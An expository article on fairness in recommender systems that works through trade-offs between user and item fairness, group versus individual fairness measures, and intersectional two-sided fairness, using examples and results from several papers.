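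The theorem gives the direction of the effect, but an even split does not always reduce the price of fairness to zero. Suppose that a third paper, C, is worth 0.5 to everyone, and that readers again divide evenly between A and B. Nobody likes C best, yet the strictest floor makes the system show it 47 per cent of the time, and the price of fairness rises from zero to 21 per cent. Under the strictest floor, the price can be zero only if every item is somebody's favourite.

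### Readers the system does not know

A platform can only estimate what users want, and it has the least information about new ones. Greenwood and colleagues assume that the platform treats a new user's tastes as the average of everyone else's. They define the price of misestimation as the relative loss in user fairness, measured by users' true tastes, from optimising with such estimates.

Their second theorem concerns how an item floor affects this price, which a small example illustrates. Readers of one type value three papers at 1, 0.02 and 0.01, and readers of the other type value them at 0.01, 0.02 and 1. Each type makes up 40 per cent of readers. The remaining 20 per cent are new readers, some of each type, but the platform estimates that each values the papers at 0.505, 0.02 and 0.505.

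With no floor, the system can pick at random between the first and third papers for each new reader. New readers then see their favourite half the time and score 0.505, so the price of misestimation is just under 50 per cent. With the strictest floor, the system has to show the middle paper often. Showing it to a known reader takes a utility of 1 from one of the other papers, while showing it to a new reader seems to take only 0.505. The system therefore shows new readers the middle paper every time, and they score 0.02. With accurate estimates of their tastes, every reader would have scored at least 0.51, so the price of misestimation is 96 per cent.

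If each known type makes up more than 1/n of users, where n is the number of items, the price of misestimation can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent under the strictest floor. Without a floor, some optimal policy always keeps it to 50 per cent or less. Maximising the score of the worst-off user does not protect new users here, because the strictest floor already determines what each user sees.

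### The arXiv prototype

To test whether real tastes resemble those in the theorems, Greenwood and colleagues inferred the interests of 178,260 authors from their 139,308 computer science papers posted before 2020. The system then recommended papers from a set of 14,307 posted in 2020. Since new papers have no readers yet, it compared the text of abstracts. It represented each abstract by its word frequencies, with more weight on rare words, and scored a new paper for an author by its similarity to the closest of that author's earlier papers.

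Similarity scores averaged 0.124 when an author later cited the paper and 0.041 when the author did not. The scores therefore carry information about interest, though they explain only a small part of who cites what.

Each run took 200 random papers and 500 random authors and solved the optimisation problem for 50 values of γ. For comparison, Greenwood and colleagues sorted 20,512 authors into 41 clusters with similar interests and repeated this with all the authors in one cluster. They averaged ten runs of each kind. Among random authors, the floor did little harm to the worst-off reader until γ reached about 0.9, after which the harm rose steeply. The trade-off was steeper among similar authors, as the theorem predicts. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that a platform should apply an item floor across all its users, because the readers within one specialism who have to meet the floor all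 want the same papers.

On average, item fairness did not increase the price of misestimation for new users, contrary to the prediction. In each run, the system treated a random tenth of the authors as unknown and gave them the average tastes of the rest. The worst-off of these readers did badly even with no floor, and adding one made little difference to them. But it lowered the utility they would have had if the system had known their tastes, so the price of misestimation was smaller near γ = 1 than near γ = 0. Smaller runs that measured fairness by the sum of the logarithms of everyone's scores, or by the sum of the three lowest scores, did show signs of the predicted effect. In both, the price of misestimation increased when the floor was close to its strictest.

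### Lists, groups of users and revenue

Few services recommend only one item. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) adapted the model to lists of k items, in which every place counts equally and an item is either on a user's list or not. They also redefined an item's utility as its raw exposure, the number of lists on which it appears, whether or not the users who see it are interested.

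A further addition protects groups of users. For each user, the loss is the share of relevance given up compared with their best possible list of k items, and a group's loss L_g is the average over its members. The objective is to minimise conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst part of a range of outcomes. With G groups, it is the smallest value over τ of

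τ + [1/((1 − α)G)] × Σ_g max(L_g − τ, 0).

Here α sets the share of groups that the formula ignores, starting with those that lose least. At α = 0 the formula gives the mean loss of all groups, and as α approaches 1 it gives the loss of the worst-off group. Suppose eight groups lose 5 per cent, a ninth loses 20 per cent and a tenth loses 40 per cent. The mean loss is 10 per cent, but with α = 0.8 the formula averages only the worst two groups and gives 30 per cent. A designer who minimises CVaR therefore has to focus on those two groups. Because the groups contain only users, the measure can miss unfairness specific to a combination of user group and item group.

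The last addition is a revenue floor. Each item has a value, such as its price, and the total value of the recommendations, weighted by relevance, must be at least a set share θ of the maximum. One solver handles users, items and revenue together, whereas some other systems combine fairness goals through a voting procedure.

Seputis and colleagues tested their methods on two real datasets, MovieLens (943 users and 1,680 films) and Amazon reviews (10,000 users and 10,000 products), and on an artificial one with 1,000 users and 1,000 items. They divided the MovieLens users into nine groups by film genre and the Amazon users into 18 by product category, and they built ten groups into the artificial data. Because each choice of item is yes or no, finding the exact best lists soon becomes impractical as the data grow. They therefore used two exact solvers, SCIP and Gurobi, for problems of moderate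 size, and also tried faster approximations. One allows fractional choices and then rounds them, and others adjust the lists step by step while penalising broken constraints. In a test with 500 users, 500 Amazon products and ten items per list, rounding matched the exact solver's average utility of 0.95, and the weakest approximation reached 0.92.

With one item per user, raising the floor for items hardly changed users' average utility in any dataset. With ten items per user, the strictest floor reduced it by 15 to 25 per cent, depending on the dataset. In the test with 500 users, where γ was 0.5, the loss was only about 5 per cent if utilities are relative to each user's best list, as in the CVaR objective. Most of the loss seems to come from the strictest floors, as in the arXiv runs.

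Minimising CVaR narrowed the differences between groups. Under the other objectives, recommendations were 20 to 40 per cent less relevant for disadvantaged groups than for advantaged ones. Seputis and colleagues report that CVaR improved recommendations for the worst-off groups without much harm to the rest. In the Amazon test, they set α at 0.95 with 18 groups. Since 5 per cent of 18 groups is less than one group, the objective there amounts to helping whichever group is worst off, which a simpler rule would also have done.

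Moderate floors for items, with γ between about 0.3 and 0.6, also raised simulated sales, but this result depends on the simulation's design. It removes a product once someone buys it, so spreading exposure prevents popular products from selling out early. This assumption fits second-hand clothes better than films or papers. The simulation also gives unpopular products higher values, so showing them more often tends to raise revenue by construction, as Seputis and colleagues acknowledge.

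### Whether longer lists end free fairness

Seputis and colleagues conclude that "free" fairness, meaning an item floor that leaves users no worse off, disappears once users get several recommendations. They attribute the earlier result to two conditions: one item per user, and far more users than items. In their example of 1,000 listeners and ten artists, they reason that every listener can hear their first choice while each artist still reaches 100 people. This fails if all 1,000 listeners prefer the same artist, because 900 of them must then hear someone else. The theorem of Greenwood and colleagues depends on the mixture of tastes, not on the number of users. With identical tastes, the loss to readers in the two-paper example is 44 per cent whether there are ten readers or ten million. Seputis and colleagues name diverse preferences as the underlying cause elsewhere in their paper, and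 users do not outnumber items in any of their full datasets.

The sizes of the datasets also affect how to interpret the flat results for single recommendations. The floor is a share of the highest minimum exposure that any set of lists could achieve. In the full MovieLens data, 943 users with one place each cannot cover 1,680 films, so that minimum is zero and the floor has no effect. With ten places per user, there are 9,430 places, enough to show every film five times, and the floor can constrain the lists. If the experiment used the full table, part of the contrast between short and long lists comes from this change. The other two datasets have equal numbers of users and items, which avoids this problem and makes their results better evidence.

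Raw exposure can also raise the price of fairness for the same floor. In the two-paper example, where a fifth of readers prefer A, equal exposure requires the system to show A to half of all readers, and the price of fairness is 33 per cent. It was 19 per cent under the normalised utilities, because showing A to a reader who prefers it counts for more, so A needs fewer showings. Greenwood and colleagues also tried pure exposure in small runs with 20 papers and 40 authors, and the trade-off was still milder when tastes varied.

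Another experiment with lists suggests the opposite. In *A Reproducibility Study of “User-Item Fairness Tradeoffs in Recommendations”*, Honig, Oey and colleagues (2025) repeated the arXiv study, added Amazon book reviews and tested recommending several items at once. They confirmed the original findings and found that the loss to users from item fairness shrank as users received more items. Seputis and colleagues do not discuss this result.

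Both patterns can occur in one small example. Four readers each value a different paper at 1. The other three readers also value the first reader's favourite at 0.8, and every other match is worth 0.2. If each paper must appear on the same number of lists, the loss in average utility is as follows.

| Papers per reader | Loss from equal exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 0% |

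With one paper each, all readers get their favourite. With two, three readers want the same second paper, but only one can have it. With three, two of those readers can have it, and with four, everyone sees every paper. In this example, the loss to readers rises because they agree more about their second choices than about their first. Seputis and colleagues attribute the rising loss to the less relevant items that fill the later places, but a list without any floor also has to fill those places.

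The findings of Seputis and colleagues therefore show that fairness to papers does not always come without loss to readers when the system recommends lists. They do not contradict the theorem, which concerns single recommendations and the worst-off reader rather than the average one. Seputis and colleagues leave for future work a formal account of when longer lists increase this loss. Testing their explanation would require varying list length while holding the diversity of tastes and the definition of item utility fixed, and then varying each of those in turn.

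## Fair to groups, unfair to individuals: an experiment with nine fairness measures

The arXiv prototype protected the single worst-off reader, while the later work on lists protected the worst-off groups. Neither kind of fairness implies the other, so a designer with data on groups can't assume that making a recommender fairer to them also makes it fairer to the people in them. How much the two differ in real systems depends on whether individual fairness means treating similar people similarly or serving every user equally well.

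### Whether the two ideals conflict

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, considers an employer whose software favours men. After the employer corrects it, a rejected man complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns argues that the real disagreement in such cases is about why the groups differ, whereas many technical papers treat it as a trade-off between individual and group fairness.

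Group fairness is usually motivated by the concern that people should not lose out through circumstances beyond their control. Individual fairness can address the same concern through the choice of which people count as similar. Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from group A on the SAT, an American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It can then treat an applicant from A with 1500 points as similar to one from group B with 1600. This individual fairness measure helps the disadvantaged group much as equal admission rates would. Binns pairs the measures as follows.

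| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity on raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity on scores adjusted for group | Equal selection rates |

Measures in the same row express the same assumption, and conflicts arise between measures in different rows. Similarity on raw scores, an individual measure, conflicts with equal selection rates, a group measure. Two group measures can conflict in the same way, as calibration and equal false positive rates did in the COMPAS dispute.

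Binns argues that software cannot avoid judging people by generalisations about a group, though a defender of individual fairness might say they deserve to be judged on their own merits. Software gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so each combination of features is in effect a small group.

The argument is convincing about principles, but two measures in the same row can still require different decisions. If group A's scores are group B's shifted down by 100 points, adding 100 points to A's scores and applying one cutoff admits the same share of each group. If A's scores are also more spread out, the shares will differ at most cutoffs. Equalising the shares then means rejecting some applicants while admitting others with the same adjusted score. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) derives conditions that guarantee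 group and individual fairness are compatible. It defines group fairness as the most accurate predictions that have the same distribution in every group. Binns also accepts that decision-makers have no clear process for choosing a measure of similarity.

### One index for groups and individuals

Rampisela notes that most measures of individual fairness in recommender research ignore similarity between individuals and reflect only how much effectiveness or exposure varies across all of them. An evaluator can therefore compare group and individual fairness directly by applying the same inequality index to the groups' average scores and to individual users' scores.

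The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when one person out of many has everything. For N scores in ascending order, x₁ to x_N, it is

Gini = Σ_j (2j − N − 1)x_j / (N Σ_j x_j).

Suppose that two women have nDCG scores of 0.04 and 0.64, and two men have scores of 0.04 and 0.36. The women average 0.34 and the men 0.20, so the Gini coefficient between the groups is 0.14/1.08, or 0.13. Across the four users, the coefficient is 2.12/4.32, or 0.49. The group averages hide the gap between the well-served and the badly served member of each group.

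The Atkinson index compares the average score with an equal-score equivalent, the score that would be just as good overall if everyone had it. In the version used here, the equivalent is found by averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result. The equivalent is 0.25 for the women, 0.16 for the men and 0.2025 for all four users. The index is 1 minus the equivalent divided by the average, which for all four users is 1 − 0.2025/0.27 = 0.25.

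Unlike the Gini, the Atkinson index splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

1 − A_individual = (1 − A_between)(1 − A_within).

The between-group part applies the index to the groups' equivalents, 0.25 and 0.16, weighted by group size. Their average is 0.205, so this part is 1 − 0.2025/0.205 = 0.012. The within-group part is the average of the two groups' own indices, weighted by their shares of the total score, which is 0.241. Subtracting each part from 1 gives 0.988 and 0.759, and multiplying these gives 0.75, as it should. Because the between-group part uses equivalents, it can be above zero when two groups have the same average but scores are more unequal in one of them.

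### Films, jobs and music

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, compared the two kinds of fairness on three datasets.

| | MovieLens (films) | JobRec (job titles) | LFM-1B (music artists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test users | 620 | 523 | 16,611 |
| Attributes | Gender, age, in work or not | Degree, experience, field of study | Gender, age, continent |
| Intersectional groups | 12 | 36 | 29 |
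| Median group size | 31 | 7 | 59 |

The experiment used four language models from 2024 as recommenders, each with seven to nine billion parameters. One prompt listed up to ten items from the user's history, gave up to ten later choices as examples of good recommendations, and asked for ten more. A second version added the user's sensitive attributes, for instance that a film viewer was a woman aged 18 to 24 who worked as a writer. Each model was run with both prompts, making eight runs per dataset. A recommendation counted as correct if its name closely matched that of an item the user chose in the last part of the data.

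For groups, Rampisela and colleagues used nine measures from earlier research and the Atkinson index. The nine include the range, standard deviation and Gini coefficient of the groups' averages, and the average of the worst-off quarter of groups. For individuals, they used the standard deviation, the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index. The results here are for one model, GLM-4-9B, without attributes in the prompt.

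| | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals | Users with no correct recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.130 | 0.705 | 62% |
| JobRec | 0.828 | 0.956 | 95% |
| LFM-1B | 0.162 | 0.462 | 34% |

On MovieLens, this run had the lowest Gini of the eight, both between groups and between individuals. Its Atkinson index was 0.015 between groups and 0.636 between individuals, which leaves a within-group component of about 0.63. Nearly all the measured inequality was therefore between people with the same gender, age band and working status. Adding attributes to the prompt generally changed little, except for Ministral-8B on the music data, where average nDCG fell from 0.31 to 0.21.

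Fairness scores also got worse as Rampisela and colleagues defined groups by one, two and then three attributes, and they were worst for individuals. Part of this pattern comes from how the measures are calculated. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, proved that when an index is the sum of a between-group and a within-group part, dividing groups further can never reduce the between-group part. The same is true of the Atkinson index. In the four-user example, it is 0 when everyone is in one group, 0.012 with two groups, and 0.25 when each user is a separate group. The maximum possible Gini also rises with the number of groups, from 0.5 for two to 0.92 for twelve. A worse score for finer groups is therefore weak evidence that people who belong to several groups face an extra disadvantage.

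### Why the measures rank systems differently

A service with no data on its users' attributes could use a measure of individual fairness in place of a measure of group fairness if both ranked systems in the same order. Rampisela and colleagues tested whether such measures agree using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation coefficient. It is the number of pairs of systems that two measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

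Two rankings counted as equivalent if τ was at least 0.9. Eight runs make 28 pairs, so without ties, equivalent rankings could order at most one pair differently. No individual measure consistently reached 0.9 with any group measure. The closest match was between the individual Gini or Atkinson index and the coefficient of variation across groups (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Their τ was between 0.64 and 0.79, which means they ordered three to five pairs differently.

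Some disagreements between the measures come from their formulas. On MovieLens, the run with the lowest standard deviation between individuals had the highest Gini index and was the least accurate, with an average nDCG of 0.14. Standard deviation is low when nearly everyone gets poor recommendations, whereas the Gini and Atkinson indices divide by the average, so a low average raises them.

One of the nine measures, based on Kullback-Leibler divergence (a distance between two sets of shares), requires effectiveness to be proportional to group size. Under the formula in Rampisela's thesis, a group ten times as large as another should have an average score ten times as high. The measure therefore penalises a system that serves large and small groups equally well.

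By the Gini index, the rankings did agree at the top, with the same run fairest for both groups and individuals on every dataset. That run was also the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, each time, so better recommendations in general may explain the agreement.

### Unfairness or luck

The high individual figures are partly a result of how the test works. In the MovieLens run, 62 per cent of users had no correct recommendation and scored 0. That puts the Gini at 0.62 or more, even if all the other users had the same score. If the system served everyone equally well, giving each user a 38 per cent chance of at least one correct recommendation, a single test would still leave about 62 per cent of users with a score of 0.

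A user's score depends partly on luck, because it is based on ten recommendations and the items the user happened to choose in the last fifth of the data. A film that would have suited the user counts as wrong if the user never rated it. Averaging over a group removes much of the luck that remains in individual scores, so the gap between 0.130 and 0.705 overstates the difference between the two kinds of fairness. We can't tell by how much from one test. Testing the same users over a second period would help, since lasting unfairness would affect the same people again.

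Small groups have the same problem to a lesser degree. The smallest MovieLens group had two members, and some groups in the other datasets had one. On JobRec, only 11 to 34 of the 523 users got a correct recommendation, depending on the run. Generalised cross entropy, another of the nine measures, rises by a nearly fixed amount for every group whose average is zero, so its published values imply that between 21 and 28 of the 36 groups had no correct recommendations. The JobRec figures are therefore weak evidence about either kind of fairness. Groups this small also need special statistical tests.

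The comparison of rankings is also sensitive to small changes. With eight runs, reversing one pair changes τ by 0.07. The two prompts often gave nearly the same results, so there are effectively fewer than eight independent systems. However, Rampisela and colleagues report similar findings for two conventional recommenders.

### When a designer equalises the groups

Rampisela and colleagues compared finished systems and left the effects of fairness methods to future work. Their results therefore show that a system can be much more equal between groups than between individuals, but not how making the groups more equal affects individuals.

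The four-user example shows why no general answer exists. If the designer raises the better-served man's score from 0.36 to 0.64, the two groups have identical scores, both indices fall to 0 between groups, and nobody is worse off. Across individuals, however, the Gini index falls from 0.49 to 0.44 while the Atkinson index rises from 0.25 to 0.26, because the Atkinson index gives more weight to the two users left at 0.04, who are now further below the average.

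Speicher and colleagues proved a more general result for classifiers, using indices in which inequality between groups and inequality within groups add up to the total. Suppose that, among classifiers that meet some standard of accuracy, the one with the least total inequality does not also have the least inequality between groups. Minimizing inequality between groups alone must then increase inequality within groups by enough to raise the total.

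Speicher and colleagues also applied an existing method to the COMPAS data with increasing strictness. The method constrains a classifier to narrow the gap in false negative rates between white defendants and others. To measure inequality, they assigned a benefit of 2 to an undeserved favourable prediction, 1 to a correct prediction and 0 to an undeserved unfavourable one. As the gap between groups narrowed, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality rose over part of the range. This was a direct test of an intervention, but it covered only one method and one dataset, and the researchers chose the benefit values. In a separate analysis of a classifier without the constraint, inequality between groups never exceeded about 0.01 at any cutoff, while total inequality reached nearly 0.6, so methods that target only differences between groups may leave most of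 the inequality in place.

### Choosing a measure

In the thesis, Rampisela concludes that evaluators should measure both group and individual fairness. They need not calculate every measure, since some rank systems in nearly the same order. Others, however, contradict each other. One measure may also score almost every system near the fairest end of its scale, while another spreads the same systems widely. Some measures are therefore better for comparing systems than for judging whether one system is fair.

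Rampisela also proposes a measure that brings similarity between users back into individual fairness. Pairwise User unFairness takes every pair of users, multiplies the difference in how effective their recommendations are by how similar the users are, and averages the results. A gap therefore counts more when the two users have similar histories. Only one earlier measure for individual users took account of similarity, and it compared the items in their lists regardless of whether the users liked them.

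The new measure still requires someone to decide which users are alike, the choice Binns identified. If similarity is based on past behaviour, earlier recommendations may have given women and men with the same tastes different histories. The measure would then give less weight to any gap between them.

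## Horror films for women: unfairness where user groups and item groups cross

A fairness measure that divides users into finer groups still averages over everything each user likes. A recommender can serve women and men equally well overall while neglecting women who like one genre and men who like another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of unfairness in *Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation*. Evaluators can detect it only by checking each combination of user group and item group.

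### Twenty users behind equal averages

Their example has 100 men and 100 women as users, and a catalogue of horror and romance films. Ninety of the men prefer horror and ten prefer romance, while 90 of the women prefer romance and ten prefer horror. The system recommends one horror film to each man and one romance film to each woman.

| Users who get the genre they prefer | Prefer horror | Prefer romance | All |
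|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 of 100 |
| Women | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90 of 100 |
| All | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 180 of 200 |

The rule suits 90 per cent of each sex and reaches 90 per cent of the audience for each genre, and both genres get 100 recommendations. It therefore passes a test of user fairness and a test of item fairness, yet no woman who likes horror and no man who likes romance gets a suitable film. Also splitting the users by age or occupation may not reveal the problem, because it depends on the genre of the films. Women who are never shown horror films also have fewer chances to click on them, so the feedback loop may make the problem worse.

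In earlier work on predicting ratings, *Addressing Marketing Bias in Product Recommendations*, Wan, Ni and colleagues (2019) paired types of customer with types of product image. On ModCloth, a women's clothing site, customers who wore larger sizes left 7,038 reviews of products pictured only on small models, about 755 fewer than would be expected if size and picture were unrelated. Most of the algorithms they tried predicted ratings more accurately for some pairings than for others, and they proposed evening out the errors. Wang and colleagues applied the idea of pairing user and product groups to ranked lists.

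### Recall in each cell

Suppose that a designer has divided the users into P groups and the items into Q groups, with no overlaps on either side. An intersectional two-sided group is one of the P × Q cells formed by crossing them, such as women paired with horror films. Wang and colleagues measure how well the system serves a cell by recall. For user u and item group j, with a list of K items,

recall(u, j) = relevant items from j in u's list / all relevant items from j that u has not yet tried.

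If a woman would enjoy four horror films that she hasn't seen and her list includes one, her recall for horror is 0.25. The cell's utility is the average recall of its users, excluding those who have no untried items they would enjoy in that item group. A system satisfies ε-intersectional two-sided fairness if the utilities of any two cells differ by at most ε, a small number. In the example, two cells have a utility of 1 and two have 0, so the system fails for any ε below 1.

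This condition resembles separation but applies only when the outcome is positive. It holds when films that users would like are recommended to them equally often in every combination of user group and film group.

Wang and colleagues looked for the pattern in MovieLens-1M. They kept only children's films and horror, which left 4,403 users and 568 films. They then trained a standard recommender with Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which takes no account of fairness, and used lists of 20 films. Average recall was almost equal for women (0.507) and men (0.502). But across the four combinations of sex and genre, recall ranged from 0.4125 for women and horror to 0.5215 for women and children's films, which is 26 per cent higher.

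They then tried three existing fairness methods. FairNeg is designed to equalize recall across groups of items by changing which unchosen items the model learns to rank lower. StreamDRO is designed to improve recommendations for the worst-served users. MultiFR is designed to equalize performance for users and exposure for items at the same time.

| Cell | BPR | FairNeg (items) | StreamDRO (users) | MultiFR (both) |
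|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, children's films | 0.5215 | 0.5042 | 0.5202 | 0.5151 |
| Women, horror | 0.4125 | 0.4258 | 0.4121 | below 0.4125 |
| Men, children's films | 0.4669 | 0.4490 | 0.4696 | 0.4671 |
| Men, horror | 0.4814 | 0.4956 | 0.4816 | 0.4809 |

As intended, FairNeg cut the difference in overall recall between the two genres, from 0.034 to 0.002. It also helped the worst-served cell, and the gap between the best and worst cells fell from 26 to 18 per cent. Within each genre, though, recall changed by nearly the same amount for men and women, rising for horror and falling for children's films. FairNeg therefore helped men who like horror, whom the system already served fairly well, and hurt men who like children's films, whom it served badly.

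FairNeg did not reduce the part of the unfairness specific to the combination of sex and genre. Under BPR, women's recall was 0.1090 higher for children's films than for horror, while men's was 0.0145 lower, so the two sexes' genre gaps differed by 0.1235. Under FairNeg, they differed by 0.1250. Raising or lowering recall by the same amount across a whole genre or a whole sex cannot change this difference.

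The pattern also persisted under StreamDRO and MultiFR. StreamDRO changed no cell by more than 0.003, and the largest known change under MultiFR was 0.006. The results are averages over only five training runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

### How ITFR trains on cells

Wang and colleagues' method, Intersectional Two-sided Fairness Recommendation (ITFR), changes how the recommender learns. A film that a user would like competes for a place in the list with films the user would not like and with others the user would like. ITFR therefore aims to make the model equally good in every cell at telling liked films from the rest, and to keep it from giving systematically low scores to the liked films of any one cell.

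Training starts from the BPR loss, which compares a film i that a user chose with a film j that the user did not choose. The loss is −log σ(s_i − s_j), where s is the predicted score and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. It is small when the chosen film scores far above the other. A cell's training loss, L, is the average of this loss over the cell.

A low training loss doesn't guarantee good recommendations on new data, so ITFR first looks for cells where the low loss is fragile. It replaces L with the highest loss that a small change in the model's parameters θ could produce:

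L̂(θ) = max L(θ + δ), over all changes δ of length at most ρ.

Suppose two cells both have a loss of 0.30, but a small change can raise the first to 0.32 and the second to 0.50. The second cell's loss is "sharper", so it counts as worse served under L̂. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so ITFR approximates it by taking one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

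The next component decides how much weight each cell gets in training. An existing method, GroupDRO, gives more weight to groups with higher losses. ITFR instead gives more weight to cells whose training helps the others, with extra credit for helping badly served ones. The contribution of cell a to cell b is the reduction in b's loss after a training step on a, which ITFR estimates from how closely the two cells' gradients (the directions of steepest change in their losses) agree. It then calculates

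C(a) = Σ_b β_b × contribution of a to b, with β_b = L_b^γ / Σ_c L_c^γ,

and multiplies a's weight by exp(ηC(a)), before rescaling all the weights to add up to 1. The settings γ and η control how strongly the method favours cells with high losses and how fast the weights change.

For example, suppose the loss on horror films is 0.64 for women and 0.16 for men, with γ = 0.5. The β weights are then two thirds for women and one third for men. A training step on the women's cell lowers the women's loss by 0.05 and the men's by 0.01, a weighted total of 0.037. A step on the men's cell lowers the women's loss by 0.03 and the men's by 0.06, a weighted total of 0.040. ITFR would shift weight towards the men's cell, because learning about horror films from men also helps women who like them, whereas GroupDRO would shift it towards the women's cell.

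The last component deals with competition among liked films. BPR controls only the differences between scores, so the films of one genre can all score higher than those of another. The model normally calculates a score by multiplying matching entries in the user's and the film's lists of numbers, or vectors, and adding the products. For a user with the vector (0.6, 0.8), a film with the vector (3, 4) scores 5 and a film with the vector (0.6, 0.8) scores 1, even though both vectors point in the same direction as the user's. ITFR divides each score by the lengths of the two vectors and multiplies it by a constant τ. Both films then score τ, and all scores lie between −τ and τ.

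### Results on films, news and music

Wang and colleagues tested ITFR on three datasets: MovieLens with six genres, clicks on articles from the news service Tenrec, and listening records from LastFM. They measured inequality with the coefficient of variation across cells and also reported average recall in the worst-served quarter of cells.

| | MovieLens | Tenrec | LastFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 2 sexes × 6 genres | 3 age groups × 4 channels | 2 sexes × 4 genres |
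| nDCG, BPR | 0.3611 | 0.1750 | 0.1655 |
| nDCG, ITFR | 0.3605 | 0.1818 | 0.1704 |
| Worst quarter, BPR | 0.2398 | 0.2703 | 0.0538 |
| Worst quarter, ITFR | 0.3023 | 0.3075 | 0.0956 |
| Variation, BPR | 0.2026 | 0.1269 | 0.3398 |
| Variation, GroupDRO | 0.1145 | 0.1342 | 0.1923 |
| Variation, ITFR | 0.0646 | 0.0793 | 0.1772 |

ITFR had the lowest variation of the seven methods on every dataset. GroupDRO, applied to the same cells, came second on MovieLens and LastFM but did worse than plain BPR on news. Much of the benefit on the first two datasets may therefore come simply from training on cells. In a separate MovieLens test, GroupDRO also worked better when it weighted the cells than when it weighted the sexes and the genres separately.

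Removing one component at a time showed that each contributed. The search for fragile losses mattered most on Tenrec, and the collaborative weights mattered most on LastFM. Normalisation helped fairness on MovieLens and Tenrec. On Tenrec, balancing the losses and normalising the scores reduced unfairness only when used together.

These tests also show that ITFR was fairer but somewhat less accurate than BPR with normalisation. Adding normalisation to BPR, without balancing the losses, gave the best accuracy of all the combinations but was not effective for fairness. The loss of accuracy did not appear in the main comparison, which used BPR without normalisation, because ITFR gained accuracy from a component that the baseline lacked.

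### Gaps between genres and gaps between sexes

On MovieLens, ITFR raised recall in six of the 12 cells and lowered it in the other six. Women's recall for horror rose from 0.2145 to 0.2958, and men's recall for crime films fell from 0.3982 to 0.3636. Men's recall for crime films had been 86 per cent higher than women's recall for horror, and was now 23 per cent higher. But men's recall for horror also rose, from 0.2471 to 0.3270, so the gap between men and women for horror narrowed only from 0.033 to 0.031.

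Wang and colleagues also reported the variation between genres for users of the same sex and the variation between sexes within a genre. On MovieLens, these were 0.193 and 0.089 under BPR, and ITFR reduced the variation between genres by 70 per cent and the variation between sexes by about half. On LastFM, ITFR halved the variation between genres but reduced the variation between sexes by only 15 per cent. Most of the inequality that ITFR removed was between genres. For someone mainly concerned that women get worse recommendations than men with the same taste, the improvement is smaller than the headline figures.

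Since ITFR appeared in 2024, researchers have questioned whether different genres need equal treatment. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, reran the original code on MovieLens-1M, using ten random splits of the users and a measure based on nDCG instead of recall. Their baseline included the normalisation, so the comparison isolates the effect of balancing the losses. ITFR reduced the largest gap between women and men in any genre. It also shifted utility between genres, from a 21 per cent fall for science fiction to a 51 per cent rise for horror, where the gap between women and men widened. ITFR's own standard compares all the cells at once, so this is not a failure by that standard.

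Taturyan and colleagues propose an alternative, conditional utility parity, which compares women with men within each genre and lets utility differ between genres. They train 19 ranking systems once, then search for the best proportions in which to choose among them at random. A target for each genre prevents the method from closing a gap by serving both sexes badly. With the targets at 90 per cent of the original level, the mixture narrowed the gap in every genre and changed no genre's utility by more than 10 per cent. Training took about two minutes, and finding a new mixture then took less than ten milliseconds. ITFR needed 38 minutes on the same computer and offered no direct control over the trade-off.

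The alternative measures how much of a user's total utility comes from each genre, averaged over all users, including those with no interest in the genre. Romance makes up 40 per cent of women's relevant films in this dataset and 28 per cent of men's, so even a perfect ranking would show a gap. Taturyan and colleagues describe a version restricted to interested users, as in ITFR, but parity in every genre would then not guarantee parity overall.

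### Recall and exposure

Wang and colleagues measure recall but not exposure. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022) had already defined a measure of exposure for the same cells in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*. They square the difference between actual and target exposure in each cell, then average the squares over all cells. They call the result group-of-users-to-group-of-items fairness (GG-F), and lower values are fairer.

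One of their examples is a job site with four candidates, two men and two women, and four jobs, two well paid and two badly paid. Every job suits every candidate, so the target is to show each candidate each job with a probability of 0.25. If the site shows men only the well-paid jobs and women only the badly paid ones, each with a probability of 0.5, every job gets the right exposure overall. But exposure is off by 0.25 for every combination of candidate group and job group, which gives a GG-F of 0.0625.

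In the horror and romance example, GG-F is only 0.01, although recall is zero in two cells. If the target follows tastes and each genre counts as one item, men should see horror 90 per cent of the time but see it 100 per cent of the time, and exposure is off by the same 0.1 in every cell. A system could reduce GG-F to zero by showing horror to ten women picked at random and romance to ten men picked at random. On average, only one of the ten women who like horror would get it. Wang and colleagues prefer recall because exposure can reach the right group and still miss the people who want the item.

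Recall can also miss unfairness because it counts only interests that appear in the data. Taturyan and colleagues simulated 8,000 job seekers whose true interests did not depend on sex. They deleted some records of women's interest in managerial jobs and of men's interest in administrative jobs, then trained ranking systems on the rest. Measured against true interests, the overall gap between the sexes stayed close to zero, but women got increasingly poor recommendations for managerial jobs and men for administrative ones. A real platform can test only against its incomplete records, so it could find equal recall in every cell and miss the problem.

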